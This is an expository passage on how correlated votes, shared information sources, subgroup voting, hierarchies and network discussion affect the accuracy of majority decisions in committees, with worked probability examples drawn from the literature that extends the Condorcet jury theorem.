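If members always follow one of a fixed number of sources, even a very large committee's majority can't be certain to be right, because all the sources can be wrong at once. The number of blocs must grow with the committee, but that isn't enough, since a committee could have a million tiny blocs and one with half the seats.

It is enough that the largest bloc's share of the seats goes to zero. If members always follow their source and bloc b has a share s_b of the seats, the variance of the share of correct votes is

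V = 0.24 · Σ s_b².

The sum of the squared shares can't exceed the largest share, so V goes to zero as the largest share does. Ladha's bound, the guaranteed minimum probability that the majority is right for a given competence and variance, then goes to 1. For example, if no bloc has more than 100 members, a committee of a million contains at least 10,000 blocs and is almost certain to be right. The result still holds if the blocs grow without limit, as long as the committee grows faster.

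Limit accuracy can be 1 even if a few blocs keep fixed shares of the committee, provided the shares of all other blocs shrink to zero. If the fixed blocs together hold a share S, the worst case is that all of them are wrong, and the share of correct votes then approaches 0.6(1 − S). This is more than one half when S is below one sixth, so limit accuracy is 1 below that threshold and less than 1 above it. The threshold is the same as in the opinion-leader model, at other levels of competence too.

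In practice, the number of blocs sharing those seats matters more than whether the limit is exactly 1. A single bloc with 19 per cent of the seats lowers the limit accuracy to 0.6. If ten blocs with separate sources hold 1.9 per cent each, the majority is wrong only when all ten sources are wrong, about once in ten thousand decisions.

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, give a condition that covers every pattern of dependence. They define a voter's effect as the probability that the group decides correctly when that voter is right, minus the same probability when that voter is wrong. If every voter has competence p and no effect exceeds δ, they prove that majority accuracy is at least

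1 − δp(1 − p)/(p − ½).

For p = 0.6 the bound is 1 − 2.4δ. In a committee of 101 equal blocs whose members always follow their source, each member's effect δ is about 0.01, so the bound guarantees an accuracy of about 0.975, close to the actual accuracy of 0.98.

A voter's effect differs from the voter's power to change the result. In one of their examples, all the voters vote alike, so the majority is right with probability p at any size. No single voter could change the result, yet every voter's effect is 1, because the group is right exactly when that voter is. The members of a dominant bloc are in the same position, so checking that no member has too much voting power would not detect the problem.

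### One more member, or one more source

Suppose a committee has two blocs of two members each, every member always follows their bloc's source, and a coin breaks ties. The committee's accuracy is 0.6. If a fifth member joins one of the blocs, that bloc has three votes out of five and accuracy stays at 0.6. If an equally competent fifth member instead follows a new source, the members following any two of the three sources can outvote the rest, and accuracy rises to 0.648.

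Enlarging a bloc can also make the majority less accurate. If two newcomers who always vote like the first member join a committee of three independent members, the resulting bloc holds three of the five votes, and the majority's accuracy falls from 0.648 to 0.6.

A single newcomer rarely changes anything in a large committee, so it is more useful to compare groups of recruits. If a committee has five blocs of 20 members who always follow their bloc's source, spreading 40 more people over those blocs leaves the majority's accuracy at 0.683. Forming two new blocs of 20 instead raises it to 0.710. Reaching 0.846 would take 25 blocs, however many people sat in each.

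Adding members to existing blocs raises accuracy more if members sometimes judge for themselves, because each new member adds a private judgment. With five blocs whose members follow their source 40 per cent of the time, the majority's accuracy is about 0.84 for 105 members and 0.89 for 1,005. Without a new source, it can't exceed 0.913, however many members join.

Independence can also be worth a sacrifice in competence. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, works out the exchange rate for a committee under one opinion leader. Reducing the average probability of following by ε raises the guaranteed accuracy at least as much as increasing Δp, the margin by which private judgment favours the correct alternative, by λ if

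ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(1 + Δp).

If members with competence 0.6 follow the leader 20 per cent of the time, the formula gives the same 0.1 increase in the margin for raising their private competence to 0.65 as for reducing the probability of following to about 0.133. When the leader is wrong, either change raises the share of a large committee voting correctly from 48 to 52 per cent. The formula comes from a worst-case guarantee, so it is least informative when the leader is nearly always right.

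Members may follow the leader to different degrees, but the guarantee depends only on the average. In one of Karge's examples, nine of ten members follow with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.15, and the tenth follows with probability 0.9. The average is 0.185, and replacing the tenth member with someone who never follows would cut it to 0.095. When a few members who usually follow the leader account for most of the dependence, replacing them is easier than making everyone a little more independent.

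### Groups whose errors offset one another

So far the sources have been independent of one another. Suppose instead that one source tends to be right when another is wrong, as with the two newspapers. The negative correlation between groups can then cancel even strong positive correlation within them, and Ladha's bound rises.

Suppose there are five equal blocs whose members always follow their source, and exactly three of the five sources, chosen at random, are right each time. Each source still has competence 0.6. The correlation between two members is 1 if they belong to the same bloc and −0.25 if they don't. In a large committee, about a fifth of all pairs share a bloc, so the average correlation is practically zero. Exactly 60 per cent of the votes are correct every time, so the majority is always right. If the sources were independent, the majority would be right 68.3 per cent of the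 time, and Ladha's bound would guarantee only about 17 per cent.

Offsetting helps even when it is imperfect. If the sources follow this pattern in half of all decisions and are independent in the rest, accuracy is about 0.84.

Accuracy also depends on the sizes of the blocs. If one of the five grows to 40 per cent of the seats and the others shrink to 15 per cent each, accuracy falls to 0.6, even though the sources still offset each other as before. When the large bloc's source is wrong, three of the small blocs are right, but they have only 45 per cent of the votes. To prevent this in the example, no bloc may hold more than a third of the seats.

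Opposition between two blocs of equal size makes a committee more accurate only if some members vote against their party line. Suppose the blocs' two sources are never wrong together, so that both are right in 20 per cent of decisions and they disagree in the other 80 per cent. If members always follow the line, the committee ties whenever the sources disagree and tosses a coin. Its accuracy is then 0.6, the same as with independent sources. If members follow the line only 40 per cent of the time, their private judgments break the tie, and limit accuracy is 1, compared with 0.84 for independent sources.

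Arrhenius and Markström ask, but do not settle, whether an organiser could create negative correlations, or reduce positive ones, by choosing jurors who draw on different basic moral foundations. Reducing positive correlation seems more realistic, since it requires only that people rely on different things. Creating negative correlation, so that errors offset each other, would require one group to be right on the questions that mislead another.

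### Can a better way of counting undo the damage?

If a committee already has blocs, its organisers may be able to change how it counts the votes. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, propose dividing the voters into blocs that are independent of one another, finding the best decision rule inside each bloc, and then treating each bloc as a single voter. Each bloc gets the optimal weight for an independent voter, ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that its internal decision is correct. They expect the method to come very close to the best possible rule even if the blocs are slightly correlated.

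The method works well against an oversized bloc. Suppose one bloc has 51 per cent of the seats, ten others have 4.9 per cent each, and all members always follow their bloc's source, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The largest bloc decides every direct vote, so the committee is also right 60 per cent of the time. The method gives all eleven blocs equal weight because they are equally accurate, and the committee becomes as accurate as eleven independent people, at 75.3 per cent.

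The method can use new weights to correct an imbalance between sources, but it can't add a source. It therefore can't improve a committee of five equal blocs whose members always follow their source. The votes contain only five independent opinions of equal quality, and taking the majority of the five already makes the best use of them.

Members who sometimes judge for themselves deserve more weight than a single vote per bloc, though less than a full vote each. Grofman and colleagues report a formula by Guillermo Owen for a bloc of n identical votes that includes the leader's own. The leader's vote has its ordinary weight. Each of the others agrees with the leader with probability π + (1 − π)p if the leader is right, and π + (1 − π)(1 − p) if the leader is wrong, so the total weight is

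ln[p/(1 − p)] + (n − 1) · ln{[π + (1 − π)p] / [π + (1 − π)(1 − p)]}.

For p = 0.6 and π = 0.4, ten identical votes have a weight of 1.95, slightly less than that of five independent votes. As π approaches 1, the second term vanishes and the bloc counts as one vote.

The best rule may require choosing the alternative with fewer votes. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is always wrong, perhaps because an opponent has the resources to deceive exactly one person. Nobody knows which voter it is. If the other two are independently right with probability 0.9, any given voter is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right only when both undeceived voters are, which has probability 0.81. But a unanimous vote must be wrong, because it includes the deceived voter's. Following two-to-one majorities and reversing unanimous votes therefore raises the probability of being right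 to 0.82.

Three such groups can be combined into a committee of nine. A direct vote is then right with probability 0.886, and counting each group's majority as one vote raises this to 0.905. Reversing the votes of any unanimous group before counting gives 0.914. The committee does better than nine independent voters with the same competence, who would reach only 0.733, because votes within each group are negatively correlated, unlike votes within a bloc.

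Shapley and Grofman also prove that if the members are interchangeable, weighted voting is optimal, and such reversals cannot improve on it, exactly when a majority of every possible size is more likely to be right than wrong. A large committee with one source violates this condition. If members with competence 0.6 follow the source 40 per cent of the time, the winning side gets about 76 per cent of the votes when the source is right and 64 per cent when it is wrong. As the committee grows, the accuracy of a rule that accepts majorities above 70 per cent and reverses smaller ones would approach 1, while the accuracy of majority rule would approach 0.6.

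No sensible committee would adopt that rule, because it requires knowing exactly how often members follow the source. If they in fact followed it 10 per cent of the time, a right source would produce a majority of 64 per cent, and reversing that majority would turn a correct decision into an error. The example still shows that the votes contain the information in the members' private judgments, even when majority rule fails to extract it.

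Changing the rule can also remove Häggström and colleagues' guarantee for voters with small effects, which they show holds only for weighted majority voting. For any other rule that treats the two alternatives alike and never makes an alternative lose because it gained a vote, they construct a pattern of dependence in which every voter is right more often than not, every effect is zero, and the rule always gives the wrong answer.

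Weighting blocs also requires knowing who belongs to which. Grofman and colleagues propose a shortcut, which is to estimate each member's weight from how often that member agrees with the majority. When one bloc dominates, this gives its members more weight than outsiders, when they should get less. Members of a solid bloc with 51 per cent of the seats always agree with the majority, while outsiders with the same competence of 0.6 agree with it 52 per cent of the time. Since the proposed weight is proportional to the excess over one half, a bloc member would get 25 times the weight of an outsider. Shapley and Grofman mention a successful use of the shortcut in unpublished work by Nicholas Miller, where the combined answers of people taking a multiple-choice exam scored well above the average test-taker.

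A relatively expert member can set a further limit on accuracy. Suppose a committee of ten thousand consists of five equal blocs, the members of each bloc always follow its own source of competence 0.6, and one independent expert with competence 0.9 joins. The expert's weight is 2.20, while the five blocs have a combined weight of 2.03. The best rule is therefore to follow the expert even against a unanimous committee, and no voting rule can be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Six independent members of competence 0.6 would outweigh the expert. A sixth bloc would also let the committee overrule the expert when all six sources disagree with the expert, but this would raise accuracy only to about 90.1 per cent.

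The limit is stricter still if the blocs' sources get their opinions from the expert. Suppose each source repeats the expert's answer 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Every source is then right 82 per cent of the time. The votes contain no evidence beyond what the expert knew, even though a committee with many blocs may look like a large group of able and separate advisers. No counting rule can therefore be right more than 90 per cent of the time, however many blocs there are.

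## Does it help to vote in subgroups first?

In a two-stage vote, each subgroup decides by majority, and a second majority vote counts the subgroups' decisions. Giving each bloc a single vote is one example, and elections by district work roughly the same way. If the members are independent and equally competent, dividing them always makes the committee less accurate. If they share sources, dividing them can make it more or less accurate, depending mostly on which members are grouped together.

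### Nine members in three subgroups

Nine independent members with competence 0.6 decide correctly with probability 0.733 in a direct vote. If they split into three subgroups of three, each subgroup is right with probability 0.648. At least two of the three are then right with probability 3 × 0.648² − 2 × 0.648³, or 0.716.

The two procedures can disagree only when the nine votes split five to four. Suppose five members are right, but three of them are in the same subgroup and the other two are in different subgroups. The correct answer then has a majority of the votes but wins only one subgroup. There are 27 such patterns, with a total probability of 27 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴, or 0.054. Subgroups can also help. If only four members are right, but there are two in each of two subgroups, the correct answer wins those subgroups and the decision. There are also 27 of these patterns, with a total probability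 of 27 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁵, or 0.036. Voting in subgroups first therefore lowers the probability of a correct decision by 0.018.

Boland and colleagues showed in 1989 that, in general, if members vote independently and p is between one half and 1, a direct vote is more accurate than a two-stage vote with an odd number of equal, odd-sized subgroups. The nine-member case suggests a short proof. Reversing every vote in a pattern where the subgroups overturn a correct majority gives a pattern where they overturn a wrong one. The reversed pattern has fewer correct votes, so it is less probable whenever p exceeds one half. The same argument covers votes with three or more stages.

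This holds only if all members are equally competent. The weighted vote described earlier for two experts and three weaker members is more accurate than a direct vote, and it is equivalent to a two-stage vote in which each expert forms a subgroup of one.

### The worst way to divide a committee

Böttcher and Kernell (2021) ask in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* which way of dividing a committee into subgroups loses the most accuracy. The table shows several ways to arrange 81 independent members with p = 0.6. The third column gives how many members a direct vote would need to be equally accurate.

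| Structure | Accuracy | Equivalent direct vote | Fewest votes that can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote | 0.966 | 81 | 41 |
| 27 subgroups of 3 | 0.944 | about 61 | 28 |
| 3 subgroups of 27 | 0.943 | about 61 | 28 |
| 9 subgroups of 9 | 0.937 | about 57 | 25 |
| Four stages of threes | 0.899 | about 39 | 16 |

Many small subgroups do slightly better than a few large ones when we swap the number of subgroups with their size, which had led earlier researchers to conjecture that more subgroups are better in general. Böttcher and Kernell prove that accuracy is lowest when the number of subgroups equals their size, so that N members form √N subgroups of √N. Their intuition comes from the last column, which gives the fewest votes a side can win with. For l subgroups of k members, this minimum is (k + 1)(l + 1)/4. For a fixed total membership it is smallest when k = l, which makes it easier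 for a wrong minority to win.

Their proof compares how steeply accuracy rises with competence at p = ½, so it applies most directly to members who are barely better than chance. In *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (2019), Kao and Couzin had already found by computation that the minimum is close to √N for competences between 0.55 and 0.70.

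How the members are divided matters little once the subgroups are large. Near p = ½, a direct vote's accuracy rises with p at a rate of about √(2N/π), as given earlier. In a two-stage vote, the rates of the two stages multiply to give √(2k/π) × √(2l/π), or (2/π)√N, which is the same for any k and l with the same product. A two-stage vote is therefore about as accurate as a direct vote with 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the members. Suppose 1,001 districts have 1,001 voters each, and every voter has competence 0.501. A direct vote would be right about 97.7 per cent of the time. A two-stage vote would be right about 94.5 per cent of the time, as would a direct vote of some 640,000 people.

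A larger committee can make up for the accuracy lost by voting in subgroups first. Böttcher and Kernell (2022), in *Examining the limits of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, report that a two-stage vote becomes more accurate when either the number of subgroups or their size increases. Its accuracy approaches 1 as the committee grows, as it does in a direct vote. The main benefit to an organisation of voting in two stages is a cheaper and quicker procedure. Berg and Paroush (1998), in *Collective decision making in hierarchies*, describe designing a hierarchy as a choice between competence and savings of time and expense.

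### Who sits where

Böttcher and Kernell see a second possible gain when the more competent members tend to abstain. In one version of their example, three subgroups have five eligible members each. In two of the subgroups, members have competence 0.9 but only three vote. In the third, all five vote, with competence 0.1. A direct vote of these eleven people is right with probability 0.685, while a two-stage vote is right with probability 0.945, because the two more competent subgroups keep two of the three second-stage votes however few of their members turn up.

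Abstention explains only part of this advantage. If all fifteen people voted, the direct vote would be right with probability 0.954 and the two-stage vote with probability 0.983. Voting in subgroups also helps because the members who are usually wrong are all in one subgroup, where their five votes count as one.

The same mechanism can waste good members. If three of nine members have competence 0.9 and the other six toss coins, a direct vote is right with probability 0.818. A two-stage vote with one able member in each subgroup of three is right with probability 0.784. If all three able members sit in the same subgroup, the probability falls to 0.736, because they can influence only one subgroup's vote and the coin tossers decide the other two.

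### Subgroups that follow the blocs

Dependence between members' votes can reverse which of the two procedures is more accurate. Suppose a very large committee has five blocs whose members always copy their bloc's source, and one bloc holds 51 per cent of the seats. If the sources are independent and each is right with probability 0.6, a direct vote has a limit accuracy of 0.6 because the largest bloc decides it. Giving each bloc one vote raises this to 0.683, the same as for five equal blocs.

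Dividing the committee into large random subgroups would not change the result. About 51 per cent of each subgroup would belong to the dominant bloc, which would win the subgroups just as it wins the direct vote. The same holds more generally, by the limit formula for shared sources. If the circumstances make a randomly chosen member more likely to be wrong than right, they make a random subgroup more likely to be wrong too. Random division therefore can't change limit accuracy as long as every subgroup grows with the committee.

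Voting in subgroups first can lower accuracy if the subgroups cut across the blocs badly, whether by chance or by design. Suppose the largest bloc has only 31 per cent of the seats and the other four have equal shares of the rest. In a direct vote any three blocs outvote the other two, so limit accuracy is 0.683. If the committee is then divided into five equal subgroups, with the largest bloc spread evenly over three of them, that bloc has a slight majority in each of the three. It therefore decides the outcome, and accuracy falls to 0.6. Böttcher and Kernell point out that the same thing happens in politics when a party draws district boundaries so that its minority of voters wins a majority of districts.

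Voting in subgroups first can make the committee less accurate, even when the subgroups match the blocs perfectly, if members sometimes judge for themselves. With five equal blocs whose members follow their source 40 per cent of the time, a direct vote has a limit accuracy of 0.913. A two-stage vote by bloc has a limit accuracy of only 0.683, because the majority in each large bloc matches its source's answer and the members' private judgments don't affect the result. In the committee with a 51 per cent bloc, the same rate of following gives 0.790 for the direct vote and 0.683 for the vote by bloc. In that committee, the vote by bloc is better only if members follow their source more than about 43 per cent of the time.

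An organiser could also weight the subgroups unequally in the second stage. Solid blocs with equally good sources should still count equally, whatever their size. But when members vote independently and are barely better than chance, the log-odds rule gives a subgroup about twice the weight of one a quarter its size. Barberà and Jackson (2006) study a related problem for unions of states, in which votes express preferences and there is no correct answer. They also relate a state's best weight to its population and the correlation among its members.

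### How subgroups can slow a shared error

Random subgroups can still help a committee of moderate size, as Kao and Couzin found for animal groups. Many animals associate mostly with a few companions. In earlier studies of fish schools of 12 to 70 individuals, subgroups usually contained two to five fish. In Kao and Couzin's model, each individual belongs to one subgroup. Each subgroup decides by majority vote, and the majority of these subgroup decisions becomes the decision of the whole group.

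They express the result as an effective group size, the number of individuals whose direct vote would be equally accurate. (The effective number of votes used earlier compares variances instead.) Each subgroup passes on only its majority opinion, so a 14 to 13 split counts the same in the second stage as a unanimous vote of all 27 members.

In what Kao and Couzin call a simple environment, where individuals judge independently and are right more than half the time, this lost information would have improved the decision. They calculated the loss for random combinations of 5 to 201 individuals, 3 to 15 subgroups and competences from 0.51 to 0.70. The effective group size was a smaller fraction of the real one in larger groups and in groups with very uneven subgroups. Having subgroups at all mattered more than how many there were. In one of their examples, 405 individuals with competence 0.53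 are right about 89 per cent of the time in a direct vote, about 85 per cent with three subgroups of 135, and about 84 per cent with fifteen subgroups of 27.

Subgroups of uneven size reduce accuracy because a subgroup of one has as much say in the second stage as a large subgroup. When Kao and Couzin weighted each subgroup's decision by its size, accuracy generally fell less. A very uneven group then behaved almost like an undivided one, since its largest subgroup determined nearly every decision.

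Their complex environment adds a shared cue, as in their earlier work on small groups. In the main example, 51 individuals each follow the shared cue 40 per cent of the time and a private cue otherwise. The shared cue is right half the time and the private cue 65 per cent of the time. An individual is right 79 per cent of the time when the shared cue is right and 39 per cent when it is wrong, or 59 per cent overall. The table compares this group with one whose members have the same competence but vote independently.

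| Structure | Independent votes | With the shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Direct vote of 5 | 0.665 | 0.617 |
| Direct vote of 51 | 0.904 | 0.527 |
| Three subgroups of 17 | 0.872 | 0.541 |
| One subgroup of 45, six individuals alone | 0.775 | 0.582 |

The last row is the best structure that Kao and Couzin found for this environment. It has seven subgroups of the most uneven sizes possible and an effective group size of 18.4. When the shared cue is wrong, a direct vote of 51 is right only about 5 per cent of the time, because a group that large has little of the chance variation that could produce a correct majority. The uneven structure restores some of that variation and is right 18 per cent of the time. When the cue is right, the structure lowers accuracy only from almost 100 per cent to 98, but when votes are independent, it lowers accuracy by thirteen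 percentage points.

Very uneven subgroups usually did best in these environments, but Kao and Couzin doubt that many animal groups could maintain them. Among equal divisions, the best number of subgroups was typically about √N, which is also the number that does worst when votes are independent. We would expect this reversal if subgroups simply make a large group behave like a smaller one, because the division that discards the most information would then bring the group closest to its best size.

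The improvement is modest, however. Even the best structure for 51 individuals is slightly less accurate than one individual chosen at random, and a direct vote of five is more accurate than either. A committee that could choose its procedure would do better to let only five members vote, but animals that need a large group for protection may not have that option.

Equal subgroups also do not prevent accuracy from declining as the group grows. If there are always about √N of them, accuracy still approaches 0.5, the reliability of the shared cue, but more slowly than in a direct vote. If six individuals always remained alone, accuracy would stay at about 0.57. Kao and Couzin leave open what happens when neighbours both form a subgroup and perceive the same local cue. Such subgroups would resemble blocs that each have their own source.

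### Trading one error for the other

A majority vote treats the two alternatives alike at every stage, whereas many organisations require a proposal to pass several levels of approval. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares three ways of deciding whether to accept a project. In a committee, all members evaluate the project and a set number must approve it. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, and each level sees only what the level below has approved. In a polyarchy, such as a market with several independent investors, one approval is enough, and another evaluator considers the project only if the previous one has rejected it.

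An evaluator can reject a good project or accept a bad one. If each of n evaluators independently approves a project with probability a, a hierarchy accepts it with probability aⁿ and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The table below shows the results for three evaluators who approve good projects with probability 0.6 and bad ones with probability 0.4. Its last column assumes that half the projects are good.

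| Structure | Accepts a good project | Accepts a bad project | Evaluations per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 0.216 | 0.064 | 1.76 |
| Committee, two of three | 0.648 | 0.352 | 3 |
| Polyarchy | 0.936 | 0.784 | 1.76 |

The hierarchy accepts few bad projects but misses most of the good ones, while the polyarchy accepts most of the good projects but also most of the bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, both make the correct decision 57.6 per cent of the time, less often than one evaluator alone. Either can still be the better choice when the two errors have different costs. Let β be the loss from accepting every bad project divided by the gain from accepting every good one. Ignoring the cost of evaluations, expected profit is proportional to the probability of accepting a good project minus β times the probability of accepting a bad one. In this example the committee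 is best if β is between 2/3 and 3/2. At β = 2 the hierarchy would make a small profit, while the committee and the polyarchy would lose money. At β = ½ the polyarchy is best.

Hierarchies and polyarchies also save evaluations, because a hierarchy stops at the first rejection and a polyarchy at the first approval. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that both compare more favorably with committees when evaluations are expensive. But a committee whose members evaluate at the same time decides sooner, and delay can also be harmful.

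Independence between firms or institutions may matter most for unusual ideas. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) explains that a polyarchy lets a second evaluator accept a project that the first rejected, while a hierarchy requires a second evaluator to approve a project that the first accepted. One of his examples is Black and Scholes's 1973 paper on pricing financial derivatives, which two economics journals rejected before one of them reversed its decision. Sah conjectures that evaluators often reject very good projects because they are unfamiliar. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) had earlier judged, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, that the conditions favouring polyarchies were the more plausible ones. Examples like Black and Scholes's paper are a biased sample, though, because few people remember the bad ideas that a second evaluator accepted.

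Adding evaluators makes a hierarchy reject more good projects and a polyarchy accept more bad ones. With ten evaluators, a hierarchy would accept a good project only 0.6 per cent of the time, and a polyarchy would accept a bad one more than 99 per cent of the time. A committee can instead raise the number of approvals it requires as it grows. Sah and Stiglitz show that if the two errors are equally likely, the best number rises by about one for every two new members, so the best rule approaches a simple majority.

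If the two errors are not equally likely, a very large committee may need a threshold other than a simple majority. If the evaluators are independent, accuracy approaches 1 as the committee grows, provided the required share of approvals lies between an evaluator's probability of approving a bad project and the probability of approving a good one. For the jury of 101 described earlier, whose members convict too readily, requiring 76 votes to convict instead of 51 would raise accuracy from about 51 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

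If evaluators are independent and equally able, no arrangement of subcommittees can be more accurate than a single committee of the same people with the best threshold, because the total number of approvals contains all the evidence in their votes. Subcommittees could only save evaluations or time. This helps answer Sah and Stiglitz's question of why simple organisations exist when subcommittees with well-chosen thresholds might do better. A theorem by Moore and Shannon on building reliable circuits from unreliable relays shows that nesting committees inside committees without end removes all error. Sah and Stiglitz attribute this to the unlimited number of evaluators and argue that one large committee would achieve the same. In the earlier table, 81 members voting in four nested stages of threes were only as accurate as about 39 members voting directly.

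## What does discussion before the vote do?

In most real committees, members talk before they vote. Exchanging evidence can make them more competent, but if they only pass on opinions, members who began as independent judges come to be right or wrong together, even if they never had a shared source of information. The effect of discussion on a very large committee therefore depends on what its members exchange and who talks to whom.

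### Copying until the vote

Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, model a committee whose members exchange opinions but not evidence. It has n free voters, who know nothing at the start, and a few committed leaders, who never change sides and have no vote. At each step, a randomly chosen free voter consults another free voter or a leader, then adopts that person's opinion with probability r and the opposite opinion with probability 1 − r. The vote takes place once the starting opinions have lost their influence, which takes on the order of n² steps.

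In the fully mixed case, a voter is equally likely to consult anyone. Suppose voters always copy the person they consult (r = 1), and three leaders support the correct alternative while two oppose it. Each voter's final opinion can then be traced back through a chain of copying to one of the five leaders. Each leader is equally likely to be the source, so every voter has a competence of 3/5, or 0.6.

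The same reasoning gives the correlation between two votes. If we trace one voter's chain backwards, it is as likely to meet another voter's chain as to reach any particular leader, so the two chains meet before either reaches a leader with probability 1/6. The votes are identical if the chains meet and independent otherwise, so their correlation is 1/6, whatever the number of voters.

Braha and de Aguiar derive the full distribution of the vote. In a very large committee, the share x of correct votes varies from one decision to the next with density 12x²(1 − x), a beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of leaders on each side. Limit accuracy, the probability that x exceeds one half, is 11/16, or about 0.69. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the voters consulted only the leaders, not each other.

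| Free voters | Majority accuracy after discussion | Consulting only the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| 101 | about 0.68 | about 0.98 |
| Limit | 0.6875 | 1 |

Competence is 0.6 in both columns, so the whole loss of accuracy comes from dependence between votes. The effective number of votes never exceeds six, however many people vote. Adding leaders would help. With thirty leaders in favour and twenty against, competence would still be 0.6, but the correlation between votes would fall to 1/51 and limit accuracy would rise to about 0.92.

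Braha and de Aguiar prove that in fully mixed committees of any odd size above one, the majority after discussion is more accurate than a single member, but less accurate than it would have been if voters had listened only to the leaders. The proof assumes that most leaders are right and that voters copy more often than they oppose.

Copying can lose information even when members have good reasons to copy. Suppose members with competence 0.6 announce their votes one after another, and each weighs the earlier votes against a private judgment. Once one alternative leads by two votes, no single judgment can outweigh the lead, so all later members vote with it. Economists call this an informational cascade, after work by Bikhchandani and colleagues in 1992. If members trust their own judgment whenever the evidence is balanced, the correct alternative is the first to lead by two with probability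 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and later votes add no information, however many there are.

### One contrary response in a hundred

Pure copying at least preserves the leaders' 60 per cent. If voters sometimes adopt the opposite of what they hear, competence itself falls as the committee grows. With α₁ leaders for the correct alternative and α₂ against, it is

p = ½ + (2r − 1)(α₁ − α₂) / (2[α₁ + α₂ + 2(1 − r)(n − 1)]).

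The table keeps the three leaders against two and sets r at 0.99.

| Free voters | Competence | Average correlation | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.570 | 0.123 | about 0.65 |
| 1,001 | 0.520 | 0.038 | about 0.58 |
| 10,001 | 0.502 | 0.005 | about 0.53 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.50002 | 0.00005 | about 0.503 |

Braha and de Aguiar explain that growing support for the correct alternative provokes resistance to it. The chains of copying give a more exact account of the mechanism. With 10,001 voters and five leaders, the average chain is about 2,000 steps long, and one step in a hundred reverses the opinion. An opinion is therefore reversed about twenty times along such a chain, and by the end it is about as likely to be the opposite of the leader's as the same. An opinion is certain to pass unchanged along a chain of any length only if r = 1.

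As the committee grows, the margin by which competence exceeds one half shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the chance variation in the share of correct votes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches one half for any fixed r between ½ and 1. The average correlation between votes also goes to zero, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Pivato's theorem on correlated voters doesn't apply here, because it requires competence to stay above one half by a fixed margin.

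The collapse depends on the assumption that the number of leaders stays fixed while the committee grows, so each voter hears a leader less and less often. If each voter instead talks to about eight random others and all five leaders, however large the committee becomes, an approximation that Braha and de Aguiar develop for random networks gives a competence of 0.595 at every size when r = 0.99. The average correlation goes to zero as the committee grows, so accuracy approaches 1. Chains in such a committee are only two or three steps long and seldom contain a reversal. The result about contrary responses therefore applies to large committees whose members hear almost nobody except each other.

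### Hubs and neighbourhoods

Voters who talk only to certain others form a network, and Braha and de Aguiar simulated four kinds of network. Each network had 501 free voters, who had about eight contacts each. For each value of r, they ran the process on 1,000 networks, but the ring has only one form, so they ran the process on it 1,000 times. They scaled down the leaders' influence so that voters heard leaders about as rarely as in a fully mixed committee.

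| Network | Contacts | Correlation | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Each pair linked by chance | Close to full mixing | Close to full mixing |
| Scale-free | A few hubs with very many contacts | Higher than random | Lower than random |
| Ring | The four nearest voters on each side | Lower than random | Higher than random |
| Small-world | A ring with a few links moved at random | Lower than random | Higher than random |

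This ordering held for r between 0.8 and 1 and for three strengths of leadership, each with leaders' weights in the ratio five to two. Because the ratio is the same, competence in the fully mixed committee with pure copying is 0.714 at each strength. The strongest leaders, with weights 5 and 2, produce a correlation of 0.125 and a limit accuracy of 0.89. The weakest, with weights 0.75 and 0.3, produce a correlation of 0.49 and a limit accuracy of about 0.75.

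Hubs make the majority less accurate because many chains of copying merge at them. On a ring, opinions spread slowly and mostly within a neighbourhood, so distant voters stay nearly independent. Small-world networks had the largest advantage when Braha and de Aguiar moved one link in a hundred. The advantage was smaller when they moved one in five, which makes the network more like a random one.

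The simulations with leader weights of 5 and 2 also tested whether the two theorems about full mixing carry over. On all four networks, the majority after discussion was more accurate than one voter but less accurate than when voters heard only the leaders. Keeping discussion local therefore reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The simulations cover only one committee size, and their hubs are no better informed than other voters. A network with unusually well-informed hubs might perform quite differently.

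### Following the majority of one's friends

Free voters in that model have no judgment of their own. *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks* (Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz, 2012) instead studies members like Condorcet's, who have independent opinions and each have a better than one-half chance of being right. In each round, every member adopts the majority opinion among their friends, and after some number of rounds the whole committee votes.

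Mossel and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy after this kind of discussion. They assume that an extra correct opinion at the start can never turn a later opinion from right to wrong, and that the rules treat both alternatives alike. Under these conditions, the final decision is at least as accurate as one member's first opinion. Each member's final opinion is too, so discussion cannot lower competence. Contrary responses violate the first condition, which is why they can do much more harm.

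On some networks, discussion raises members' competence considerably. Suppose members sit in a large circle and each follows the majority among themselves and their two neighbours. Two neighbours who agree will never change their minds, and members between such pairs gradually join one side or the other. By a formula of Mossel and colleagues, competence rises from 0.6 to about 0.66, and limit accuracy is still 1. In networks where every member has the same large number of friends and no group is nearly cut off from the rest, the whole committee eventually agrees on the correct alternative if that alternative starts with a big enough lead.

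Two members are of the same social type if they could exchange places without changing the network of friendships. The paper's main theorem is that the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of members in the smallest type grows, however many rounds of discussion there are.

If one type stays small, the committee can fail at any size. Mossel and colleagues construct an example with competence 2/3 in which three members are friends with everyone else but not with each other. The other members form separate groups of four and are friends only with their own group and the three. Each of them therefore hears seven opinions, including their own.

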